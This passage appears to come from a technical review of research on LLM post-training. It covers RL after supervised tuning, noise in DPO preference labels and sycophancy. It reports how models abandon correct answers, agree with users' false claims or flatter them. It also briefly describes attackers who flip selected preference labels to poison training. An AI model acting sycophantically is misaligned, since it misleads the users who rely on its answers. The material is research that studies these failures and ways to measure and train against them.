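RL can't improve model A, while model B can learn from almost every question. Most real models fall in between. A question that a model solves 10% of the time produces a useful group of eight answers 57% of the time, but for a question it solves 1% of the time, the figure is only 8%. Groups of 16 raise these figures to 81% and 15% but double the number of answers the model has to write. MulFeRL's written advice is another way to get a signal from questions the model always fails.

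### Supervised scores and results after RL

Kang and colleagues at Meta and Virginia Tech tested whether the best model after supervised training is also the best after RL. They trained Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B on mathematics solutions written by stronger reasoning models. Some experiments varied the number of examples and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Others kept the training procedure fixed and used the shortest solutions, the longest, a random sample or a mixture. The researchers then put all versions of a model through the same RL, with at least four runs per version, and averaged the scores over seven mathematics benchmarks. Each run took up to five days, and the experiments used more than a million GPU hours in total.

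In one setting, where Llama trained on varying amounts of the same data, the score after supervised training explained 43% of the variation in final results. Models that ranked higher before RL still tended to rank higher afterwards, but the model with the best supervised score was usually not the best after RL.

Heavy repetition of training examples was one reason a higher supervised score did not always lead to a better result after RL. Training for eight epochs on the same examples used four times as much compute as training for two and gave a higher supervised score, but a worse result after RL. Mistral's supervised score kept rising for up to four epochs, while its result after RL stopped improving after two.

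Training on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect. These solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so its supervised score rose quickly, but it performed worse after RL than a model trained on a random sample. Selection by fit may have the same problem, because it also favors answers the model is already likely to produce. Kang and colleagues list it among the methods that tend to select easy examples, but they didn't test it.

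Some repetition helped, though. Two epochs on half of the data involve the same amount of supervised training as one epoch on all of it, but in most experiments they produced a better model, both before and after RL. So a developer who never repeats an example may also end up with a worse model.

### Better predictors of the final result

Kang and colleagues found two measures that predicted the final result better than the supervised score. One is the loss on examples held out from the supervised data. This loss rises when a model trains too long on repeated examples, even if its benchmark scores are still improving.

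The other is pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right. This would separate the two models above, since model A would score 50% and model B almost 100%. If a model makes n attempts at a question and c are right, the estimate for k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one right answer in four attempts, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

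To compare the predictors, the researchers fitted a line to half of the models and used it to predict the final results of the other half. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions:

| What varied | Model | Supervised score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of data and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Amount of data and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
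| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't compare models trained on different data sets, because some sets are harder to predict than others regardless of overfitting.

Each row of the table is based on only 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. The researchers also used the best result from several RL runs and checkpoints instead of the average, so the figures may partly reflect luck.

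Qwen3 4B behaved differently, and the researchers excluded it from the prediction tests. Supervised training raised its score substantially, but its result after RL was often no better, and sometimes worse, than without supervised training. When the researchers varied the choice of examples, its final result improved only with the longest solutions or a mixture of the longest and shortest.

In these experiments, the feedback was whether each answer was right or wrong. A model's improvement during RL therefore measures how much it learned from feedback through weight updates, but only for the least informative kind of feedback. The tests didn't include criticism, so they don't show how supervised data affects a model's ability to use feedback within a conversation.

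### Varied solutions to the same problems

RL tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, so much of the variety has to come from earlier training. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version fine-tuned on reasoning data and a third that had also gone through RL. They gave each model up to 640 attempts at 60 AIME problems. The fine-tuned model solved far more of the problems at least once than the base model did, and the RL model solved fewer than the fine-tuned one. But these were finished models that differed in more than their training stage, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

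Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*. They used simple rules to label the steps, such as case splits and checks, in a large pool of correct solutions. They then selected two training sets of the same size, one with solutions that differed as much as possible and one with solutions that resembled each other. They trained Olmo 3 7B on each set, then applied the same RL to both models.

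On puzzle types absent from the supervised data, the model trained on varied solutions solved 16.9 percentage points more of the questions within eight attempts than the other model. Over the whole test, it alone solved 1,133 questions, and the other model alone solved 53. The comparison used a single run of each model.

Varied solutions still raised the average on ten mathematics benchmarks by 3.4 to 6.2 points after RL, even when one model wrote the whole pool. This is useful evidence because another experiment in the same study compared solutions from one model with solutions from twelve, and the extra models might have been better at mathematics.

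The researchers also checked whether varied solutions gave RL more to learn from. Before RL, they sampled eight answers to each of 64 mathematics questions. The model trained on varied solutions produced both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of the questions, compared with 46.9% for the other model, although its average accuracy was slightly lower. The group formula predicts this pattern, but the difference is only five questions.

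The 16.9-point gap probably overstates what a developer would gain, because the similar solutions came from one dense cluster and few developers would choose data that narrow. On three public data sets, Zhang, Wu and Li compared their method with random selection and four more elaborate methods. Their method had the best average score in every comparison, with relative gains of 1.2% to 10.8%. It took around three hours on ordinary processors to select from about 2.1 million solutions, while methods that run a language model over every solution needed at least 64 GPU hours.

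### Different steps or different words

Solutions to the same problem can differ only in wording, or they can take different steps. In the pens example, one solution could divide 12 by 3 to get four packs and multiply by £2, while another could multiply 12 by £2 and divide the £24 by 3. In *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used algebraic rules to generate alternatives like these. A program checked each new solution, and a language model turned it back into text. They compared this data with the original solutions, paraphrases of them, and correct solutions the model had written itself.

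The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after supervised training and then after RL:

| Supervised data | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original solutions | 55.9% → 76.9% | 63.6% → 83.0% | 62.1% → 72.5% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 55.7% → 74.4% | 67.6% → 80.7% | 66.4% → 71.9% |
| Paraphrases | 62.3% → 74.5% | 75.3% → 82.9% | 72.2% → 75.2% |
| Different steps | 61.7% → 77.0% | 73.4% → 83.1% | 67.8% → 76.4% |

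Paraphrased solutions always gave the best score after supervised training, while solutions with different steps always gave the best score after RL. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that the data with the best supervised score may not be the best data for RL. It is weaker evidence that variety helps, because for the two Qwen models the lead over the original solutions was less than 0.1 points, or about one question out of 1,319.

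Variety in the supervised data may help RL, but results on FOLIO, a test of formal logic, also show that it isn't the only thing that matters. FOLIO has no written solutions, so the "original" data contained only final answers, and models trained on it showed almost no variety in their reasoning. Qwen2.5 3B trained on this data still reached 75.6% after RL, below the 78.3% it reached with varied steps but above the 72.5% with paraphrases.

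Adding more solutions didn't always help either. After RL, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored highest on GSM8K, at 75.1%, with up to five solutions per problem. Allowing up to 20 lowered the score to 73.1%.

### How wrong labels limit preference tuning

If some of the labels in preference data are wrong, they limit how strongly the model can learn to prefer the better answer.

For a question x with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻, DPO uses the loss

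L = −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

The margin m measures how far training has moved the model towards the better answer:

m = β × [log(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))]

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the model before preference tuning, and β is a constant that controls how far p can move from p₀. If training doubles the probability of the £8 answer and halves that of the £24 answer, the bracket is log 4, or about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.14.

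If every label is correct, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the loss itself sets no limit. Now suppose a random fraction e of the labels is the wrong way round. The average loss becomes

−(1 − e) log σ(m) − e log σ(−m)

Its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − (1 − e). The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which means σ(m) = 1 − e. Solving for m gives

m = log((1 − e) / e)

| Share of labels flipped | Largest useful margin |
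| --- | --- |
| 1% | 4.60 |
| 10% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |

Beyond this point, the flipped labels push the margin down harder than the correct ones push it up. The derivation assumes that:

- one answer in every pair is truly better, so a careful annotator would always choose it;
- each label has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the pair;
- the model learns the average of many labels and doesn't memorize individual ones;
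- training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

In practice, a large model that sees each pair several times may memorize the wrong labels. The margins on the mislabeled pairs then grow in the wrong direction, and the limit no longer applies.

*ROPO* (2024) gives a more general result for cases where careful annotators would disagree. If a share P* of them would prefer the first answer, the model learns the preference

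P = P* + (1 − 2P*) × e

With P* = 1, this gives 1 − e as before. With P* = 0.8 and 10% of labels flipped, the model learns a probability of 0.74. An evenly split preference stays at 0.5 because the flips in each direction cancel out.

In both versions, randomly flipping labels weakens the preference but reverses it only if more than half of the labels are wrong. Even a small margin can allow a large change in behavior. With β = 0.1 and 30% of labels flipped, the model can still multiply the odds of the better answer over the worse one by about 4,800. If seemingly random errors do serious damage, the likely causes are too little data, memorization, or errors that aren't random.

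### Correcting for flipped labels

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) tested how much damage flipped labels do and whether a different loss can repair it. They flipped each label in a set of 10,000 preference pairs with a probability of 40%, then trained GPT-2 large, a small model, on those pairs to write positive film reviews.

One existing remedy gives the label as written a weight of 1 − e and the reversed label a weight of e. This is the same formula as the average loss above, so it deliberately limits the margin even when the label is correct. Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the reversed label's loss:

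[(1 − e) × loss as labeled − e × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2e)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on correct labels. The correction needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as much data for the same accuracy, where e is the fraction of labels flipped. That is about 1.6 times as much data with 10% of labels flipped, and 25 times as much with 40%.

After 1,000 training steps, a separate model scored the reviews from 0 to 1:

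| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| DPO, correct labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| Weighted loss, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| Corrected loss, 40% flipped | 0.99 |

Ordinary DPO's performance fell surprisingly little when 40% of its labels were wrong, and the corrected loss function eliminated the drop. But generating positive reviews is an easy task. The researchers had also removed pairs with nearly equal scores, and they set the corrected loss function using the known share of flipped labels, which a developer would have to estimate.

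The correction also assumes random flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) considers an attacker who flips selected labels to steer the model towards a particular behavior. A few well-placed flips can do more harm than the overall flip rate suggests. The paper's defense removes or down-weights the pairs with the greatest influence on training. This introduces some bias, because influential pairs may also be correct.

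### Learning from pairs of weak answers

Preference tuning can work even if neither answer in a pair is good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that what matters most is the difference between the two answers. They first showed this with an artificial goal, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings:

| Training | Headings afterwards |
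| --- | --- |
| Supervised, on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Supervised training moved the model towards three headings, fewer than it already wrote. DPO taught it that more headings were better, and because the preference pairs set no limit, it ended up turning almost every word into a heading. This shows both the strength and the danger of learning from differences between responses.

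The researchers then applied the idea to general performance, starting with the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, they labeled an answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as better than one from a 1.5-billion-parameter version, without checking either answer. Preference tuning on these pairs raised the average to 63.4, well above the 3-billion-parameter model's own 57.5. Tuning instead on the official Tülu 3 preference data, which has answers from much larger models and ratings by GPT-4o, raised it to 63.0.

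Gains grew with the difference in quality between the two answers, but levelled off once the average difference reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. In a related experiment, reversing the labels made the model slightly worse than before training, so the improvement depended on which answer was labelled as preferred.

Labeling pairs by model size is imperfect because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. The size-based labels matched GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs. When Geng and colleagues relabeled the pairs with GPT-4o, changing about a fifth of them, the trained model averaged 62.9 instead of 63.4. This small difference fits the derivation above, in which a moderate number of wrong labels weakens a preference without reversing it, although GPT-4o's labels may also have been wrong.

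Geng and colleagues also use a simple classifier to explain mathematically why two weak models can teach a stronger student model. Suppose the correct parameter vector points in direction θ*, and the two weak models' vectors have alignments of 0.4 and 0.2 with it. Subtracting the second model's vector from the first's leaves a component of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 in the correct direction. Both models' errors remain as noise, but when there are many parameters, they rarely align with the student's own errors. Training can therefore help if it stops before the student learns too much of the noise.

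Two of the 21 combinations of Qwen models made Tülu worse. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. All of these answers were probably better than Tülu's own would have been. DPO's loss depends only on the difference in likelihood between the two answers, so it can fall even if both become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. This happened in both cases, and the researchers suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behavior.

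These results support the suggestion in TurnWise that preference tuning depends less on the absolute quality of answers than supervised training does. An imperfect revision might therefore still be useful if developers pair it with a worse first answer. Geng and colleagues didn't test revisions, though, and their benchmarks measure general performance with no feedback in the prompt.

### Annotators who don't notice a swapped choice

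People often hold the preferences they report only weakly. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* using choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that their choice has been swapped for another. Fifty online annotators each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked them to explain their choice showed the answer they had rejected.

The annotators failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One had preferred an answer that linked Lucifer's name to Venus to explain why he is called the morning star. After the swap, the annotator praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

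The result suggests that asking annotators to explain a choice is a poor way to check it. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swap came after the choice. Some annotators may also have noticed the swap without saying so, and some explanations described the answer the annotator had originally chosen.

Agreement between people gives a better idea of the error rate. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels on 56.1% of pairs, and the data set's creators had reported 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. If the researchers and annotators were judging by the same true preference and made random errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply that about 25% of labels were wrong. The real rate could be lower, because some disagreements reflect differences in taste.

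### What flipped labels do to a reward model

Wu also trained reward models on the same Anthropic data set of about 160,000 answer pairs, after randomly flipping up to half of the labels. A reward model scores one answer at a time, but its training loss has the same form as DPO's, where the margin is the difference between the two answers' scores.

Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the average margin in a model with 86 million parameters. In a model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 33%. The formula in *ROPO* predicts that, for nearly even preferences, flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the margin by 1 − 2e. The margin should therefore halve at 25%, which lies between the two results.

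Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, by only 0.9 points. This also follows from the derivation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and moderate random noise narrows the gap between the scores without reversing their order. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a substantial loss of signal.

Which labels were wrong mattered more than how many. Most of the signal survived when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, but flipping the 30% with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it. These flips break the assumption that errors are random, since every label in the chosen group is wrong. Real errors probably also concentrate on close pairs, where annotators are least certain, but they wouldn't reverse every label there.

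A reward model trained on flipped labels can also appear to work when it doesn't. Wu had a separate model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to pick the best one. When half of the labels were flipped, the reward model's choices were no better than random, according to the one trained on unaltered labels. But its own scores for its choices still rose as it had more answers to choose from. Its scores had also become more closely related to answer length.

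Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always noticed, while the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. Some of the models that noticed seem to have relied on the reasoning in their first reply. When that reply contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

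Models were much less reliable when Wu correctly described their choice but said the other answer was much better and asked them to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4% across the 13 models with valid results for this test. If a developer discusses a judgment with a model before recording it, the label may reflect the developer's opinion.

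## Telling correct criticism from incorrect criticism

Changing an answer in response to an objection helps only if the objection is right. Most of the experiments described so far, including those with RL²F, can't show whether a model distinguishes correct objections from incorrect ones, because they challenge only wrong answers.

### The four outcomes of a challenge

With the pens question, a challenge can end in four ways:

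| First answer | Answer after the challenge | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £24 | £8 | Wrong answer mended |
| £24 | £24, or another wrong price | Wrong answer kept |
| £8 | £8 | Right answer kept |
| £8 | £24 | Right answer abandoned |

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. Users who challenge a wrong answer suggest the right one, and users who challenge a right answer suggest a wrong one. The table shows how many answers are right at the end:

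| How the model responds | Users challenge only wrong answers | Users challenge every answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always yields | 100 | 60 |
| Never yields | 40 | 40 |
| Mends 45 of the 60 wrong answers and abandons 4 of the 40 right ones | 85 | 81 |

A model that always accepts criticism gets a perfect score on a test that criticizes only wrong answers, even though it can't tell correct criticism from incorrect criticism.

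Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, combine the two kinds of change in one index:

benefit = (D − A + 1) / 2

D is how often the model accepts a correct objection, and A is how often it abandons a right answer. A model that always yields scores 0.5, as does one that never yields. The selective model in the table scores (0.75 − 0.10 + 1) / 2, or about 0.83.

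To test every combination, Dunlap and colleagues wrote a first answer into the chat history as if the model had given it. They found less sycophancy in OpenAI's newer models and at higher reasoning settings. But they used only two physics questions, and a model may treat its own answers differently from ones it didn't write.

### The same argument as a user's reply

Models often judge answers well when they see two side by side, but give in when a user disagrees. Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared the two situations in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using the same arguments in both. They took 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice data sets and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. The model's own answer was right in about half of the pairs, and the conflicting answer was right in the rest.

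In one condition, the model acted as a judge and chose between the two answers. In the others, a user replied to the model's answer with the conflicting one, worded in various ways. The averages below cover eight models, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick:

| How the model received the conflicting answer | Wrong answers mended | Right answers abandoned | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
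| One of two options to judge | 55.7% | 31.1% | 24.6 |
| User's reply with full reasoning | 66.4% | 45.2% | 21.1 |
| User's reply in a formal style, with the answer only | 31.7% | 16.4% | 15.2 |
| User's short comment on where the reasoning diverges | 58.8% | 38.1% | 20.8 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 64.5% | 42.5% | 22.0 |
| "The answer should be C." | 92.9% | 75.7% | 17.1 |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o mini, accepted the full argument more often when it came as a user's reply than when it was presented as one of two options. On average, the models corrected about 11% more of their wrong answers with the user's reply, but they also abandoned about 14% more of their right ones.

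The casual sentence "The answer should be C" gives no reason, yet models accepted it 84.5% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the full reasoning and 24.1% for the bare answer in a formal style. Kim and Khashabi conclude that casual assertiveness can persuade models more than reasoning does. However, only the formal messages included an instruction for the model to take its own earlier analysis into account, which may explain part of the gap.

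The quality of the argument did affect whether models changed their answers. A separate model scored 319 pairs of arguments on a 25-point scale. When models changed their answers, the user's argument scored 0.9 points higher than their own on average. When they didn't, their own scored 2.6 points higher on average.

Whether such changes raise accuracy depends on how many of the challenged answers are wrong. If that share is w, the challenges help only when

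w × share of wrong answers mended > (1 − w) × share of right answers abandoned

For "The answer should be C", this means at least 45% of the challenged answers must be wrong. For the judge setting, the threshold is 36%. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a user responds to every answer with the blunt assertion, suggesting a wrong alternative whenever the model was right. At these rates, accuracy would fall by about 59 points.

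### Vague challenges and specific reasons

A user who asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer gives the model nothing to check. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this question alone changed 4–11% of answers, while explicit false claims changed 15–34%. A justification can make a false claim more persuasive. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a wrong number from the user lowered performance on probability problems by 11%, and a wrong answer with a plausible justification lowered it by 34%. This fits the earlier finding that models follow fluent false passages more readily than bare false claims.

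Giving reasons can also overcome a model's resistance to correct feedback. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave six models 1,360 problems about cause and effect. When a model got one wrong, they either told it only that its answer was wrong or explained the flaw in its causal reasoning, such as a common cause it had overlooked. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its wrong answers when told only that they were wrong, and 90.5% when given the explanation. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 24.5% and 77.6%, based on about 50 wrong answers. The other four models corrected about 90% or more of their wrong answers without an explanation.

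This comparison included critiques of only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.2 would reject an equally detailed but mistaken critique. Chang and Geng also found that critiques phrased with authority hurt some weaker models more than they helped.

Vague doubt, such as "Are you sure?", and a stated opinion seem to work through different parts of a model. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found attention heads that carry the user's opinion to the end of the prompt before the model retrieves an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing a small set of these heads removed most of the agreement with wrong opinions and barely affected accuracy when the user gave no opinion. "Are you sure?" acted through different heads, which suppressed the original correct answer. The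 study covered only cases where the user's opinion was wrong. If the same heads also carry correct opinions, suppressing them would probably make the model harder to correct.

### Objections that leave the answer unchanged

An objection can be correct without making the answer wrong. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. In one example, candidate B has both priority and the highest score, so B should still win after the user withdraws B's priority.

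Ten open models all chose correctly at first. After some of the evidence was withdrawn, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Brief reasoning before the second answer raised the 46.7% figure to 74.5%. Telling the models to reconsider the remaining evidence helped only modestly. Fine-tuning on similar cases helped much more, but mainly on the type of task the model had trained on.

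### How hard the objection is to check

Recent models rarely give up an answer they can easily verify. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning turned off. A user asked a question and then pushed a wrong answer three times. By the end, the models had adopted the wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about well-established facts.

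For logic puzzles, the researchers measured how hard a user's false claim was to check by the smallest number of clues needed to refute it. Models adopted the claim 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% when it took 12 or 16. The researchers also tested whether each model could solve the puzzle without pressure, to separate yielding to pressure from inability. On the harder puzzles, models adopted the claim 3.5% of the time when they could reliably find the answer and 35.5% when they couldn't. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna never adopted the claim on these puzzles. Without it, they did so 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively.

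On hard problems, much of what looks like sycophancy may be uncertainty. A model that can't find the answer may reasonably give some weight to a confident user's view. On personal choices, which had no right answer, the models endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that fallacies and emotional appeals were no more effective than plain repetition. They put each appeal in front of an identical challenge, such as "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X", while Kim and Khashabi changed the challenge itself, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Kim and Khashabi's finding about casual wording. On questions with a known answer, Yang's team pushed only wrong answers, so their study can't show whether models that hold firm would accept a correct objection.

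### The case against human preferences

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing tasks. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and training against such a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

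Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe how preference training could turn this bias into behavior. In the ideal case, RL changes the original model p into

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward and a smaller β means stronger training. Suppose a user states a false belief and the model agrees 20% of the time. If every agreeing answer earns d more reward than every correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(d / β). With d = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the model would agree 40% of the time after training. If correcting answers earned 0.5 more instead, the rate would fall to 8%.

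This training amplifies an existing tendency. If the model had agreed 0.1% of the time, the same reward would raise the rate to only about 0.3%.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards favor agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each question in which a user states or implies a wrong answer, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had an instruction-tuned model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Having more answers to choose from increased sycophancy on questions where the reward favored agreement and reduced it on the others.

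This is good evidence that a biased reward can make a model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence that human bias is the main cause. The reward models favored correction on most questions, and the experiment started with already trained reward models, without measuring the preferences of the people whose judgments trained them.

Shapira and colleagues also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, although they studied this only in theory. To help a model learn from feedback, the penalty would have to apply only when the user is wrong, because penalizing all agreement would teach the model to reject correct criticism too.

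### Tracing sycophancy through training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families. They used three tests:

- SycEval measures how often a model gives up a right answer to a mathematical or medical question after a series of increasingly forceful rebuttals.
- The Perez test measures how often a model agrees with opinions the user has expressed on politics, philosophy or language research.
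- ELEPHANT measures social flattery in personal advice, such as validating the user's feelings or avoiding direct guidance.

Scores in the table are percentages, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The final OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models were also trained using RL with checkable answers.

| Test and model | Base | After supervised tuning | After preference tuning | Final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
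| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
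| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine comparisons, the supervised model already reached at least 92% of the preference-tuned model's score. Preference tuning raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in OLMo 3.

The 92% figure includes sycophancy already present in the base model, so it understates the effect preference tuning sometimes had. On the Perez test, Tülu 3's score rose by 12.7 points during supervised tuning and another 7.2 during preference tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase on that test, 11.7 points, came from the final RL stage.

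The three tests also show different effects of supervised tuning. Compared with the base models, the supervised models abandoned fewer right answers, but agreed with more opinions and flattered users more. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences. SycEval is the most relevant test for objections to a factual answer, but the table counts only right answers that a model abandoned. A lower score could mean that the model judges objections better, or that it rarely changes any answer.

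SmolLM3 also shows that the choice of starting point matters. An extra training stage between the base model and supervised tuning lowered its SycEval score to 24.5%, and supervised tuning then raised it to 53.4%.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found that base models largely kept a stated answer when a user objected, while every checkpoint after further training sometimes gave it up. In SycEval, by contrast, the base models abandoned right answers 59–78% of the time. Base models often produce malformed replies, so differences in prompting and filtering may explain some of the conflict. Both studies found the behavior before preference tuning.

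Yao and colleagues also found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most of the trained models changed high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. Uncertainty therefore can't fully explain these changes.

### What the training data can show

Yang, Zehr and colleagues looked for a source of sycophancy in the training data. They compared each model's internal state when it agreed with a user's opinion and when it disagreed, and used the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then scored training examples by how strongly they pointed in that direction. Supervised and preference data had broadly similar average scores, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many supervised examples as preference examples. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring data sets were supervised.

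These scores show a correlation, but the researchers didn't retrain the models without the high-scoring data to test whether it caused the sycophancy. The highest-scoring examples tended to include named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly track tone.

Average scores may also understate the effect of preference data because DPO learns from the difference between two answers. The preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families.

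The study also doesn't rule out human preferences as an earlier cause of sycophancy, because other preference-tuned language models wrote much of the supervised data. The results therefore suggest that removing sycophancy only at the preference stage would be too late for these models, but they don't show where it first came from.

### Training on both kinds of persuasion

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train models to accept good objections and resist bad ones. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and recorded several possible replies at each turn, which produced a tree of conversations. Each reply earned one point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. A reply such as "I disagree" could therefore score well if it led to right answers later.

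The researchers turned high- and low-scoring replies to the same message into preference pairs. Some pairs rewarded accepting a correction and others rewarded resisting a false claim. They trained models with supervised tuning and then DPO on one kind or on an equal mixture. Half of the test cases challenged a right answer with a wrong one, and the other half did the reverse:

| Training | Mistral 7B: right answers kept | Mistral 7B: wrong answers mended | Llama 3.1 70B: right answers kept | Llama 3.1 70B: wrong answers mended |
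| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.3% | 65.6% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 20.9% | 62.6% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 53.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training Mistral only to resist criticism made it keep more right answers but correct far fewer wrong ones. Balanced training improved both outcomes in Llama. In Mistral, it doubled the share of right answers kept but lowered the share of wrong answers corrected by about 6 points.

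A test that counts only changed answers can miss the harm from one-sided training. Before training, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% when a user asked "Are you sure?" After the model was trained only to resist pushback, its accuracy fell by 0.4 points, but it had started at 43.9%, partly because the model sometimes refused to answer. With balanced training, accuracy was 73.2% before the question and 73.4% after it.

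Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined whether a balanced 8-billion-parameter model switched answers. The probabilities it gave to its own answer and the proposed one were enough to predict its choice about 96% of the time. The model had learned to adopt whichever answer it gave the higher probability. This works well when the model has learned the relevant facts, but it won't protect the model from a false answer that it rates as likely.

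### A reward for each outcome

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, used RL to train models on science questions. After the first answer, a user message at random challenged it, supported it or neutrally asked the model to check it, without giving away the answer. The tone was therefore no guide to whether the answer was right. The reward depended on the outcome:

| Outcome | Reward |
| --- | --- |
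| Wrong answer mended | 1.0 |
| Right answer kept | 0.6 |
| Wrong answer kept | −0.1 |
| Right answer abandoned | −1.0 |

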